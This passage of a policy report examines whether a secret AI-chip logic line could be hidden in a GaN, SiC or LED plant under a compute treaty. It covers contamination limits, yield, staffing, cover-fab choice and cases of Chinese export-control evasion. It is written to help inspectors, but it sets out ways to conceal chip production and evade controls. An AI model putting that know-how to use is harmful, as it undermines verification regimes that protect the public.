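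GaN growth in MOCVD reactors uses large amounts of ammonia, a contaminant that particle counts don't detect. The resists for KrF and ArF scanners rely on an acid released by light, and a few parts per billion of ammonia can neutralise it and spoil the pattern. A plant with both kinds of equipment needs separate air systems or chemical filters. Innoscience runs KrF scanners on GaN wafers, so it must have solved this problem. The resists for i-line machines are much less sensitive, so an LED plant that declares only i-line lithography should be able to explain why it buys ammonia filters for its lithography bay.

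### The same dust, a different yield

Chip makers estimate losses from random defects with a short formula:

Y = exp(−A·D)

Y is the share of chips that work, A is the chip's area in square centimetres, and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A chip has A·D fatal defects on average, and the formula gives the chance that it has none.

The table applies it to four chips. The smallest is the same size as a 960 by 730 µm example in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *GaN-CMOS Wafer-Scale 3D Integration* (2020), a leaflet on radio chips. The two switches have typical sizes, and the chip in the last column is an H100.

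| Fatal defects per cm² | GaN radio chip, 0.7 mm² | GaN switch, 5 mm² | SiC switch, 25 mm² | H100, 814 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 98% | 88% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 78% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 97% | 78% | 29% | none |

At one defect per square centimetre, a maker of GaN switches loses one chip in twenty and can still be profitable, but a maker of H100-sized chips would get one working chip from about 54 wafers. The earlier estimates for a hidden 7 nm line are based on a 60 per cent yield. For chips of that size, this requires about 0.06 defects per square centimetre, a standard that a power-device plant never has to meet.

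Using the same defect density D for power devices and logic overestimates logic yield, because more of the dust causes fatal defects in finer patterns. A power device plant's cleanroom would give a higher D for 28 nm wafers than for its own.

Two other factors improve the outlook for a hidden line. Defects tend to cluster, so more chips escape them than if they fell at random. A common correction for moderate clustering, (1 + A·D/2)^−2, gives the H100 a yield of 4 per cent at one defect per square centimetre, compared with 0.03 per cent from the simple formula. Designers also build in spare processing units and switch off the faulty ones, so some chips with defects can still be used.

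Chip size matters most to yield on a dusty line. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a 300 mm wafer of H100-sized chips yields about one that works. If the chips were 100 mm² instead, 61 per cent would work, with a combined area of nearly 50 H100s. Splitting a processor up this way makes it slower and less energy-efficient, but is normal practice in the industry. A dusty line therefore rules out very large chips but not AI accelerators built from smaller ones, and an inspector who finds a defect density of 0.5 in a plant's records shouldn't exclude the plant on that basis.

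### What stray metals do

Unlike dust, metal contamination can affect every transistor on a wafer at once, even in tiny amounts. The channel of a modern logic transistor contains only a couple of dopant atoms for every 100,000 silicon atoms, so a few stray metal atoms can change its behaviour.

Gallium, indium and aluminium are p-type dopants in silicon, and arsenic is an n-type one. Logic fabs implant arsenic, but only in selected areas. Gallium also passes easily through silicon dioxide, which blocks the usual dopants. Aluminium isn't forbidden in a silicon plant, since older logic used it for wiring, but any left on the surface before the gate insulator grows can add charge to the insulator and shift the transistor's turn-on voltage.

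*Achieving sub-1 Ohm-mm Non-Recess S/D Contact Resistance in GaN HEMTs* (2019) describes gold as a fast-diffusing contaminant that shortens the lifetime of minority carriers (electrons in p-type silicon, holes in n-type). Each gold atom gives electrons and holes a place to recombine. It also helps new pairs form, so current leaks through transistors that should be off.

Some metals attack the gate insulator directly, and calcium, barium and strontium are the worst. The industry's planning limits, which apply just before the gate insulator is grown, stayed much the same from the 90 nm generation on.

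| Group | Examples | Limit, atoms per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Metals that ruin gate insulators | calcium, barium, strontium | 0.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Metals that dissolve in silicon or react with it | copper, nickel, chromium, platinum | 1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Ions that drift through the insulator | sodium, potassium | about 2 × 10¹⁰ |

For gold and gallium, 10¹⁰ atoms per square centimetre is a reasonable working limit as well. A silicon surface has about 7 × 10¹⁴ atoms per square centimetre, so the limit allows about one foreign atom for every 70,000 surface atoms. The LED-type contacts in *On the importance of Ni-Au-Ga interdiffusion* (2024) had 200 nm of gold on top, which is about 10¹⁸ atoms per square centimetre. If a shared tool transferred one hundred-millionth of that gold to the same area of a silicon wafer, the wafer would be at the limit.

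Gold contamination is hard to fix by cleaning. MKS's *Wafer Surface Cleaning*, a toolmaker's reference page, lists dilute hydrofluoric acid among the standard cleaning solutions and warns that it will not remove copper. Gold is worse because traces of it in the acid plate out onto bare silicon, so one contaminated bath can spread gold to every wafer that follows.

### What happened on shared silicon tools

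Fabs measure metals at these levels with total reflection X-ray fluorescence (TXRF). The instrument sends X-rays at the wafer at such a shallow angle that they reflect off it and excite only the top few nanometres. Each element gives off X-rays at its own energies. For more sensitivity, a technician dissolves the surface oxide in acid vapour, sweeps a droplet across the wafer to collect the metal, and measures the dried droplet.

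Waldron, Nguyen and colleagues (2011), in *Heterogeneous Integration and Fabrication of III-V MOS Devices*, used the method to track III-V materials through imec's 200 mm silicon line. They sandwiched 50 mm wafers of GaAs, InP and indium gallium arsenide between silicon wafers and heated them for ten minutes at 350 to 500 °C. Silicon that touched the III-V wafers always picked up contamination. A few centimetres away, where atoms could arrive only as vapour, they found arsenic from GaAs at 350 °C and above. Gallium didn't travel as vapour at any of these temperatures.

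The team then ran a dozen GaAs wafers through a deposition tool at 400 °C, and a silicon wafer processed immediately afterwards came out with noticeably more arsenic. At 300 °C, neither arsenic nor gallium rose above the tool's normal background. The wet benches caused little contamination because the team chose acids that barely dissolve GaAs. Test wafers showed no increase in either element, and the used acid contained less than 2.5 parts per billion of each.

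The team concluded that III-V wafers can share a silicon line if the shared hot steps stay at or below 300 °C. That limit is severe for a GaAs plant, which heats its own contacts to about 400 °C. The plant's furnaces and hot deposition tools would have to stay out of the logic route. Unlike most real GaAs chips, the test wafers had no gold contacts.

GaN is more stable than GaAs at high temperature, so the main contamination risk shifts to etching, which turns the crystal into loose gallium compounds. *Manufacturing Challenges of GaN-on-Si HEMTs in a 200 mm CMOS Fab* (Marcon, De Jaeger and colleagues, 2013) describes its analysis of gallium contamination from GaN wafers in such a fab as the first, and includes cleaning procedures. *Slashing the cost of GaN HEMTs*, by De Jaeger, Van Hove and Decoutere of the same imec team, reports that gallium on the front and back of silicon wafers stayed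 below 10¹¹ atoms per square centimetre on most tools, but could exceed 10¹² on the machines that etch GaN. A chlorine-based clean at 200 °C, which turns the gallium into a vapour, brought these levels below 10¹¹ too.

A reading "below 10¹¹" could be nearly ten times the limit for logic or well inside it. A logic fab also cleans every wafer just before it grows the gate insulator, and such cleans have removed 95 per cent of surface iron in some tests. If they removed gallium as well as they did iron, 10¹¹ would fall to 5 × 10⁹, half the limit. Imec's figures don't show whether they would, and they come from a line making power transistors with gate insulators 15 nm thick, compared with about 2 nm in 28 nm logic.

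The order of the wafers also matters. Marcon and Saripalli, in *Slashing GaN costs with SILICON*, say that imec's controls make it possible to run GaN wafers after standard silicon lots. In that order, the GaN can't contaminate the silicon, which has already left the tool. But a shared line would have to run silicon after GaN repeatedly, over hundreds of steps.

Other laboratories have reached the same general position as imec. MIT Lincoln Laboratory makes GaN radio chips on 200 mm silicon with standard CMOS tools, and Pasini (2023), in *CEA-Leti develops new gallium nitride/silicon process technology*, reports that the French research institute has a 200 mm process compatible with CMOS cleanrooms. "Compatible" here means that a silicon plant can admit the wafers, but it leaves open how close their gallium may come to an advanced logic gate. The next good evidence may come from imec's 300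 mm GaN programme, where work continues on etching p-type GaN (LaPedus, *Imec Launches 300mm GaN Program*). That step is closely related to the one that gave the highest gallium readings on the 200 mm tools.

### Doing without gold

Makers of GaN transistors traditionally used gold in their contacts because it works well, and the first contacts without it had much higher resistance. De Jaeger and colleagues measured a resistance of more than 4 ohm-millimetres with a stack of titanium, aluminium and titanium nitride, against a target below 1. Thinning the AlGaN barrier under the contact to 5 nm reduced this to about 1.25. A 2019 study added lanthanum, a metal that gives up electrons easily, and reached 0.97 without any thinning.

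Marcon and Saripalli later reported gold-free contacts that matched gold ones and formed below 600 °C. Companies that want to use old silicon fabs or save money now have good reasons to drop gold, so its absence from a GaN power plant isn't suspicious. Most LED, GaAs and InP plants still use gold.

Another approach keeps the materials in different buildings until the devices are finished. Researchers at MIT cut finished GaN transistors into pieces of 240 by 410 µm and joined them to a finished silicon chip with copper, at under 400 °C (Semiconductor Today, 2025). They avoided gold because it can contaminate the tools in most foundries and typically needs specialised facilities.

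### How mixed plants keep order

Plants that run two materials keep them apart with practices already common in logic fabs. Copper diffuses quickly through silicon and would ruin any transistor it reached, so logic fabs keep the tools and boxes for copper wiring separate from those that handle bare transistors.

| Practice | Problem it deals with | What an inspector might see |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated tools | gallium from etching, arsenic from heating | two similar machines with different rules about what may enter |
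| Colour-coded carriers | boxes and robots that pass metal from wafer to wafer | several colours in a plant that declares one material |
| Cleaning the back and edge of the wafer | metal that rubs off on wafer holders | acid tools that treat the back or rim alone |
| Gold-free contacts | gold | sputtering and etching where lift-off would be usual |
| Silicon test wafers and TXRF | slow build-up inside a tool | a log of gallium readings on bare silicon |

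The last row may be the most useful. A plant that makes only LEDs or lasers has little reason to check silicon for gallium at 10¹¹ atoms per square centimetre, because its own wafers are full of gallium or indium. A log of such readings therefore suggests that silicon devices pass through the same tools. The log is routine at a declared mixed plant such as X-FAB's Dresden fab, which runs GaN alongside analog CMOS, according to Automation Update's *X-FAB Now Offers GaN-on-Si Foundry Services* (2025).

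Inspectors could also test the backs of scrapped silicon wafers for gallium and arsenic. Finding either at levels a pure silicon fab would never tolerate would link the wafer to III-V tools. A clean result would prove much less, since a careful operator cleans the backs of wafers anyway.

### Would hidden logic stay clean enough?

How easily silicon logic can share a line depends on the declared product. SiC is the easiest to combine with it because it consists of silicon and carbon. The main worries are aluminium and the nickel in SiC contacts. X-FAB's line in Lubbock and Fraunhofer IISB's research line already handle both SiC and silicon. GaN on silicon is the next easiest. With gold-free contacts and cleaned etchers, it is probably clean enough for logic at 130 nm, roughly the limit of such plants' known scanners, but no published work settles whether it is clean enough for 28 nm. LED,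 GaAs and InP plants are poor candidates because gold is hard to remove once it gets into a tool and arsenic escapes at moderate heat.

A government might also accept worse chips than a company could sell. IRDS warns that some contamination does not show up in the final electrical test but causes failures in use. Commercial buyers expect servers to last 5 to 10 years, but a secret programme could accept accelerators that failed after two. A hidden line could therefore work to somewhat looser cleanliness limits than a commercial one.

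A separate line avoids nearly all of this. With its own air, boxes, chemicals and wet benches, it could sit next to a gold-plating hall and stay within the limits, as long as staff changed clothes and nobody moved tools across. But it would also need its own furnaces, etchers and cleaning benches, which a shared line might have borrowed from the declared product. The operator would have to order these machines, find floor space for them and explain why they are there. Inspectors can compare the number of each with the declared wafer output. If a GaN plant processes 13,000 wafers a month but owns enough wet benches for 30,000, it has either planned for growth or bought the extra benches for something else.

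## Staff and process skills

A hidden line with its own furnaces and wet benches also needs people to run them. Premise 4 is that a cover plant's staff could do logic work, or that people who could do it would not look out of place there. Whether that is true depends on the work, because running a machine, controlling one process step and making hundreds of steps fit together are very different skills.

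### Tools, steps and whole processes

Technicians load wafers, start stored recipes, clear alarms, clean chambers and replace worn parts. Much of this work depends on knowing a particular model of machine, so the skills transfer easily between products. A technician who maintains a plasma etcher in an SiC plant could probably maintain the same model in a logic fab within weeks.

A process engineer owns one step, or a small family of steps, and keeps its results within the limits the device needs. Fabs measure this control with a capability index:

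Cpk = distance from the average to the nearest limit / (3 × standard deviation)

Many plants aim for a process capability index (Cpk) of at least 1.33, where Cpk is the distance from the process average to the nearer tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations. If an engineer etches gates whose widths average the target with a standard deviation of 10 nm, Cpk is 1.67 for an SiC switch with a 500 nm gate and a tolerance of ±50 nm. For a 28 nm logic transistor with a 30 nm gate and a tolerance of ±3 nm, the same variation gives a Cpk of 0.1, and fewer than a quarter of the gates would fall within the limits. The engineer's knowledge of plasma still applies, but someone who has only made power switches has never had to find the causes of a 1 nm error.

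Process integration means making all the manufacturing steps work together. Each step can alter the results of earlier ones. For example, an anneal that activates one dopant may spread another too far. Integration engineers choose the order of the steps, divide the tolerances among them and trace a failed chip back to the step that caused the failure, perhaps weeks earlier. If each step leaves a chip intact with probability p, the chip survives n steps with probability pⁿ.

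| Success rate per step | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A simple power switch takes far fewer process steps than 7 nm logic, so a team that gets 99.9 per cent of its steps right would have a good business in switches but a poor one in logic.

Learning is also slower in logic, because each wafer takes longer to finish. A busy fab takes roughly a day to a day and a half per mask, so an SiC wafer with ten masks takes about two weeks and a 7 nm wafer with 80 takes three to four months. Engineers shorten the wait with "short loops", partial runs that test only a few steps. Wafers in a commercial fab spend most of their time queueing, so a small hidden line would process them faster, but it would have far fewer wafers to learn from.

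### Moving a finished process

TSMC's withdrawal from GaN is a useful test of integration skill because it forced customers and licensees to get products working in other plants. In early July 2025, Navitas, a US designer of GaN chips, disclosed that TSMC would stop producing GaN wafers by the end of July 2027, according to Semiconductor Today. TSMC confirmed that it would leave the GaN market over a two-year period and cited "market dynamics", according to LaPedus's *5 Reasons Why TSMC Is Exiting the GaN Market*. The exit was still due in 2027 when DIGITIMES's *格羅方德醞釀大擴產 搶先台積電氮化鎵技術授權進攻AI* (2026) appeared this September.

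TSMC's GaN business was tiny by the company's standards. TrendForce's *TSMC to Exit GaN Production by July 2027* (2025) cites Taiwanese press reports of price pressure from Chinese rivals and of output of 3,000 to 4,000 wafers of 150 mm a month, more than half of them for Navitas. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the wafer area TSMC shipped in 2025. LaPedus points out that staying would have meant investing in 200 mm lines for GaN power devices, a market that Yole expected to reach only about $2 billion a year by 2029. By comparison, TSMC sold $15 billion worth of high-performance computing chips in the first quarter of 2025.

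TSMC has licensed its GaN technology to GlobalFoundries, to the Japanese chip maker ROHM and to Vanguard International Semiconductor (VIS), a Taiwanese foundry that TSMC partly owns. Navitas is moving its products to another Taiwanese foundry, Powerchip. The schedules below come from TrendForce's *GlobalFoundries Licenses TSMC’s 650V, 80V GaN Tech* (2025), Taipei Times (2025) and Semiconductor Today's reports on ROHM and VIS.

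| New maker | Earlier experience | Planned schedule |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | silicon foundry with its own GaN work | development from early 2026, production late that year |
| Powerchip | 200 mm silicon foundry | 100-volt chips within a year; 650-volt chips in 12 to 24 months |
| ROHM | TSMC's GaN partner since 2023 | production in 2027 |
| VIS | already offered a different 200 mm GaN process | development from early 2026, production in the first half of 2028 |

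These are planned times, and they include reliability tests for customers, which a secret programme could cut short. But the receiving companies are experienced, the three licensees have a licensor willing to teach them, and a GaN switch needs only 10 to 20 masks. If these companies need one to two and a half years, the staff of an SiC or LED plant would probably need longer to get a 28 nm process with 40 to 50 masks working, even with help from the owner of the process.

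TSMC's move to Arizona is the closest equivalent for advanced logic. The company began building there in 2021, sent several hundred American recruits to Taiwan for long training, and flew in experienced Taiwanese technicians when tool installation fell behind. The first fab reached volume production of 4 nm chips in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to TSMC's annual report for 2025. TSMC therefore took more than three years to reproduce its own process, even with a supply of trained people that no hidden line would have.

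### Where TSMC's space and staff are going

Accounts differ on which TSMC fab made the GaN. The Chinese site Ijiwei, cited by TrendForce, named Fab 5 in Hsinchu and reported that TSMC would convert it to advanced packaging from 1 July 2025. Chen and Li, in *TSMC turns legacy fabs into EUV pellicle powerhouse*, link TSMC's exit from GaN to Fab 2.

Fab 2 is almost certainly the correct site for TSMC's volume GaN production. LaPedus quotes a TechInsights analyst who places TSMC's GaN on 150 mm lines, and TVBS News' *TSMC to phase out 6-inch wafer production by 2027* (2025) identifies Fab 2 as the company's only 150 mm fab. Fab 5 processes 200 mm wafers, and TSMC's annual report for 2024 describes a 200 mm version of its 650-volt transistor as still in development. The timing also fits, since TSMC announced in August 2025 that it would end all 150 mm production within two years (Lee, 2025, *TSMC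 to phase out 6-inch wafer production over two years*). Some lower-voltage GaN may have run in Fab 5, since TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Phases Out Legacy Production* (2025) cites a newspaper report that GaN spread to 200 mm fabs in 2021. The two fabs share a street address, which may explain the confusion.

The cleanroom that TSMC reportedly wants for packaging was therefore probably next door to most of the GaN production. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC to Exit 6-Inch Wafer Business in Two Years* mentions industry reports of a conversion at Fab 2, apparently also to packaging. According to Chen and Li's headline, the old fabs are turning to EUV pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off EUV masks. TSMC has reportedly told customers that both fabs will stop making wafers by the end of 2027, so any conversion of Fab 5 that began in July 2025 must be gradual.

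TrendForce also cites a report that TSMC will move staff from its 200 mm fabs into advanced packaging. The move suits their skills, because packaging lines plate copper, polish surfaces and print patterns about a micrometre wide, all of which experienced technicians and step engineers can learn. TSMC also urgently needed more packaging capacity for AI chips, so the plan is weak evidence that these people couldn't have moved to logic wafers. It does show how staff and floor space from an old power-chip site can openly enter the AI chip supply chain without anyone there making a logic transistor.

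### Bosch in Roseville

Bosch's conversion of a silicon fab in Roseville, California, is an example of how a change of product affects staff at an existing plant. NEC of Japan built the fab in 1984, and after several changes of owner it was making high-voltage chips, silicon power switches and silicon-germanium devices. Bosch bought it in August 2023 to make SiC switches, which it had been making at Reutlingen in Germany since 2021.

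Electronic Design's *Bosch to Invest $1.5 Billion in New U.S. Fab* (2023) gave the original budget and a target of mass production by 2026. The budget has since grown to as much as $2 billion, with up to $225 million of it from the US government, but the target date has held so far. Bosch announced in July 2026 that the plant was making samples and that it planned to begin commercial production by the end of the year. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Direct Funding Agreement with Bosch* (2026) calls the Roseville plant the company's largest SiC facility. Most of the money is for capacity, including new cleanroom space and a new production line, so the cost is a poor measure of how hard the staff found the change.

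The staff are the more useful evidence. Bosch kept the existing workforce through almost three years without normal production. The City of Roseville's *Bosch to receive up to $225 million in proposed CHIPS Act funding* (2024) puts that workforce at nearly 250 in December 2024, and by July 2026 the site employed more than 300 people. Bosch trained the staff with help from its other plants. According to Compound Semiconductor, they "copy smart", taking established recipes from Reutlingen and tuning them for their own tools.

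So the technicians and step engineers brought their skills with them, and the integrated process came from Germany. A hidden logic line would need an equivalent of the Reutlingen plant, one that already makes the chip and is willing to hand over recipes, test data and people. In most countries, only a domestic logic company could fill that role. An inspector who suspects a power-device plant should therefore find out whether its owner or its government also controls such a company.

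A plant's declared product is a poor guide to what its staff can do. At Roseville, for example, many of the employees made 0.25 µm silicon devices for years and could probably run a 0.25 µm logic line with modest help, although the plant's only declared product will be SiC. That skill would fade as people retired, but an inspector should still ask what a plant made before its present product and how many of its employees worked there then.

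### Why the conversions run one way

The Roseville plant switched from silicon to SiC, X-FAB's Lubbock plant added SiC to silicon, and TSMC's old fabs will reportedly be used for packaging. These few well-publicised projects are not enough to show that no LED, GaAs or SiC plant has ever become a logic fab. They do suggest a strong tendency for plants to move from silicon into other work rather than the reverse, and staff skills are only part of the reason.

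A silicon fab that adopts SiC already has most of the tools and step skills it needs, but has to learn a shorter process with looser tolerances. An SiC plant that adopted logic would need new tools, new step skills and an integration team all at once.

Commercial reasons explain the lack of precedents at least as well as technical difficulty does. A compound semiconductor company with 200 mm tools could enter logic only at old nodes, where prices are low and complete silicon fabs come up for sale. SkyWater acquired Fab 25, with its trained workforce, for under $100 million. A company that could buy such a fab would have little reason to spend years teaching LED engineers to make 130 nm logic. A government that wanted a secret line would not care about the price, though, so the lack of commercial precedents is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks.

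### How many people, and which

| Plant or company | Main work | Staff | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch, Roseville | SiC switches, 200 mm | more than 300 | samples in mid-2026 |
| SkyWater Fab 25, Texas | silicon down to 65 nm, 200 mm | about 1,000 | 33,000 a month |
| VSMC, Singapore (planned) | older silicon nodes, 300 mm | about 1,500 | 55,000 a month |
| TSMC, Arizona (first three fabs, planned) | logic at 4 nm and finer, 300 mm | about 6,000 | not comparable |
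| TSMC, whole company | mostly advanced logic | 90,557 | 15 million a year, in 300 mm equivalents |

NXP's *VSMC to begin construction of 300mm fab in second half of 2024* gives the figures for VSMC, a joint venture of VIS and the Dutch chip maker NXP. The venture expects to produce about 37 wafers a month per employee, while TSMC as a whole ships about 14. The comparison overstates VSMC's advantage because TSMC's headcount includes researchers, packaging staff and head office. Staffing at LED plants varies widely, but ams OSRAM's retreat from microLEDs, which left Kulim 2 without a product, affected only a little over 500 jobs.

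Roseville's headcount should rise once production starts. Plant Services' *Bosch receives $225M to manufacture silicon carbide power semiconductors* reports a projected 700 new jobs in the surrounding area, which may include construction work. Even if all 700 were permanent jobs at the plant, Roseville would employ about 1,000 people, half the 2,000 or so planned for each advanced fab in Arizona.

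Silicon logic plants also employ a different mix of people from LED and SiC plants. TSMC employs 44,690 professionals, mostly engineers, and 24,917 technicians, and just over half of its staff have a master's degree or a doctorate. The local college in Roseville is adding courses in mechatronics, the upkeep of machines that combine mechanics and electronics, to train people for the plant there. An LED or SiC process with five or ten masks gives specialists in individual process steps much less work.

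A hidden line making a few hundred wafers a month would need engineers for about nine areas: lithography, etching, deposition, furnaces, implantation, polishing, cleaning, copper plating and measurement. Six engineers per area makes 54. Keeping one technician in each area around the clock takes about 38 people, since a week has 168 hours and a person works about 40. With 25 people on integration and yield and 20 on air, water and gases, the total is about 140. It could easily be twice that at 7 nm, where lithography alone might need a dozen engineers.

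The extra staff needed for silicon logic production would stand out at Roseville but would be much easier to hide among the 2,300 people STMicroelectronics plans to hire at Catania. Headcount is therefore a useful check mainly at small plants.

### Whether the specialists would stand out

Whether the job titles fit is often easier to judge than the number of people.

| Specialist | Work on a logic line | Declared product that would explain the job |
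|---|---|---|
| Implant or furnace engineer | dopants and oxides | SiC switches |
| Copper plating or polishing engineer | wiring | microLEDs bonded to silicon, or packaging |
| Atomic layer deposition engineer | gate insulators about 2 nm thick | microLEDs, some GaN switches |
| Immersion lithography engineer | the finest layers | silicon photonics on 300 mm wafers |
| Mask correction engineer | distorts the mask pattern so that it prints correctly | silicon photonics, in small numbers |
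| Memory-array yield engineer | finds faulty steps from failed memory cells | none of the five families |
| Logic integration engineer | the whole sequence | none, unless the plant also makes silicon chips |

The memory-array engineer is the most telling sign of logic production among the staff, because a maker of power switches has no memory arrays to test. Logic fabs put large blocks of tiny memory cells on their test wafers because every cell has an address. When a cell fails, the engineer knows exactly where to look for the defect, and the pattern of failures often points to the process step that caused it.

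A single former logic engineer at an SiC plant is not suspicious, because people change industries. The Roseville plant, for example, can recruit from the nearby offices and plants of memory makers such as Micron and Samsung. It would be very hard to explain why a plant whose finest pattern is half a micrometre employs a dozen people with backgrounds in immersion lithography, mask correction and memory yield. The recruitment of former ASML engineers in China suggests that a determined state can hire people with even the rarest of these skills, but it would still have to give them plausible jobs.

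Premise 4 therefore fails at most plants for logic at 28 nm and finer. Staff at LED, GaAs and InP plants could run some of the tools, but their most valuable knowledge, crystal growth, is of little use on a silicon line. SiC staff could also handle implantation, furnaces and etching for logic at 250 nm and perhaps 130 nm. Only plants that also make silicon chips, as many GaN producers do, are likely to employ integration engineers, and few of those engineers will know an advanced node.

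Tracking the missing specialists may be harder than treaty proposals assume. Scher and Thiergart thought the relevant experts were few enough to monitor, which may be true of people who can integrate a leading-edge process. But TSMC's turnover of 2.9 per cent in 2025 means that about 2,500 people left that company, many of them with useful knowledge of single steps. A treaty body could not follow them all. It could more easily ask for the previous employers of everyone with a pass to a suspect plant, including contractors and staff on loan from a sister company, who would not appear on the plant's own payroll.

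## Whether an ordinary silicon fab would be the easier cover

Premise 5 is that no easier cover exists than a compound semiconductor plant. The obvious test is to look at silicon fabs making older logic, power or analogue chips on 300 mm wafers. A company that already makes silicon chips normally employs integration engineers, so an inspector who met one on the site would learn nothing. It also has oxidation furnaces, polishing machines and a steady supply of silicon wafers.

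### The same hidden line in a silicon fab

The lithography tools a silicon fab owns depend largely on what it makes. Power switches need only i-line and KrF scanners, even on 300 mm wafers. Analogue chips, which handle continuously varying signals such as sound or battery voltage, mostly use processes between 180 and 45 nm, so their makers can justify buying dry ArF scanners and occasionally an immersion scanner. Foundries that sell 40 and 28 nm logic usually print the finest layers with immersion scanners.

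| | GaN or SiC plant, 200 mm | Silicon power fab, 300 mm | Silicon foundry at 40 to 28 nm, 300 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest scanner it can easily justify | KrF | KrF | immersion ArF |
| Copper wiring | rare | thick layers on some products | up to about ten layers, mostly fine |
| Stray metals | gallium, or aluminium and nickel | some gold or platinum, which speeds up certain diodes | already within the limits for logic |
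| Integration engineers | few, unless the plant also makes silicon chips | yes, for coarse devices | yes, for logic |
| Main gaps for 28 nm logic | most of the line | immersion scanners, fine copper, thin gate insulators | none |

A power fab is only somewhat better cover than a GaN or SiC plant, because it has no ordinary use for the scanner either. The foundry is far better cover. To make 7 nm chips it would need more etching, deposition and epitaxy tools, but its existing scanners would probably be good enough. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judge that ASML's NXT:1980 immersion scanner can make 7 nm-class logic. They add that China can still import it under export controls.

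Some power-device makers also acquire tools they would never have ordered when they buy an existing fab. For example, onsemi bought a 300 mm fab in East Fishkill, New York, where IBM once made 22 nm processors. Inspectors reviewing a fab that has changed hands need a list of the tools that came with it, since the new owner's products may require only some of them.

A busy foundry also hides small quantities well. VSMC's fab in Singapore is planned to process 55,000 wafers a month, which would take 2.2 million exposures at about 40 masks per wafer. A 7 nm line making 600 wafers a month would add 48,000 exposures, or about 2 per cent, which is less than the common monthly variation in output. Its electricity use would be too small to notice in a load of tens of megawatts.

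Fab 6 in Shanghai is a recent example of the step from an older node to AI-grade logic. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, a Reuters story from March 2026, reports that Huali, part of the Chinese foundry group Hua Hong, was preparing 7 nm production at the fab, which had mainly made 28 and 22 nm chips. Research on the new process began in 2025, and Huali planned a capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing* says three people familiar with the work told Reuters that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs the Ascend AI chips, was involved.

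If "a few thousand" means 3,000 wafers, and only 20 per cent of the chips work, Fab 6 would make about 35,000 H100s' worth of transistors a month. The best estimate for a compound semiconductor plant running logic on its own declared tools was about 2,300, for the SiC venture in Chongqing. So Premise 5 fails if the only question is which plant could most easily make the chips.

### Inspectors would start with the silicon fabs

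But a silicon foundry would be on a treaty's register from the first day, and inspectors would return regularly to count its scanners and read its lot records. A government that cared more about avoiding attention than about convenience might accept a less suitable plant that inspectors would not visit.

Using an ordinary silicon fab as cover would trade one kind of exposure for another. An immersion scanner needs no explanation in a foundry, but inspectors visit foundries. An LED or SiC plant draws little interest, but an immersion scanner would be unusual there. The scanner also arrives in many crates, and its maker's engineers take weeks to install it. The argument for using an LED or SiC plant therefore works only if the scanner can reach the plant without anyone outside recording it.

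It also assumes that the register lists every capable silicon fab, but the 28 nm threshold in the 2025 draft agreement may leave some out. *China specialty foundry Hua Hong Grace rides 40nm low-power process* (Li, 2026) reports that another Hua Hong company has a 40 nm process in stable mass production and is expanding its 300 mm line in Wuxi. Nothing suggests that Wuxi makes anything but its declared products. But a register of plants making chips at 28 nm or finer could omit a 40 nm fab, which normally has immersion scanners. Such a fab would be much better cover than a laser or power-device plant and might get no more visits.

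The world has roughly 200 silicon fabs that process 300 mm wafers, so registering all of them would close the gap at a tolerable cost. A plant outside the silicon industry would offer an advantage to someone avoiding inspectors only once those fabs were registered.

### How Chinese chip capacity has been obscured

The best-documented cases of obscured chip capacity come from China since 2019, when the United States began to restrict what Huawei could buy. The main instrument is the Entity List, which names companies that suppliers may not sell American technology to without a licence. Because the restrictions apply to named companies, buyers have an incentive to order under a different name.

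SMIC has two fabs joined by a wafer bridge, a passage in which an automated overhead track carries wafers between the cleanrooms. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, also from SemiAnalysis, point out that the two work as one fab but US rules count them separately. One building makes advanced logic and is on the Entity List. The other declares older processes and could import tools that the first could not. Patel et al. infer that the buildings share equipment, but offer no direct evidence that restricted wafers crossed the bridge. The inference hardly matters for a treaty, because inspectors can treat any two fabs joined this way as one plant with all the tools of both.

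The same report describes how the memory maker CXMT relabeled a process. US rules in 2022 restricted memory with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeating lines) of 18 nm or less. In 2023 the method of calculating the half-pitch changed, which put CXMT's existing process just above the limit, and the company renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. A treaty with a 28 nm threshold would invite similar relabeling. Inspectors would do better to measure gate spacing and transistor density on finished chips.

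Huawei also got a great deal of logic without a hidden fab, by hiding that it was the customer. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that it received more than 2.9 million Ascend chips made by TSMC, in breach of export controls, and the 2024 report says that Huawei used other Chinese companies' orders to get past TSMC's checks on its customers. The draft agreement tracks every AI chip from the fab onwards, which would make this harder as long as someone examines the designs as well as the names on the orders.

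The reports about Huawei's own fabs concern hidden ownership. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American industry group, warned that Huawei was assembling fabs under other companies' names. It counted two existing plants that Huawei had acquired and three under construction (Clarke, *Huawei reportedly building secret fab network*). By May 2025 the reported total was 11 fabs run by seven companies, which made logic and memory and worked as foundries (Tsai and Li, *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, citing Korean media).

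In August 2025 the Financial Times described three plants meant to make AI chips for Huawei. Reuters' *China aims to triple AI chip output, reduce Nvidia's dependency* (2025) repeated the report and noted that the plants' ownership was unclear. Huawei told the Financial Times that it did not plan to have its own plants, but Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and runs the three plants. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) places two of Huawei's fab projects in Shenzhen and one in Dongguan, and suggests the projects obtained some ASML machines through intermediaries.

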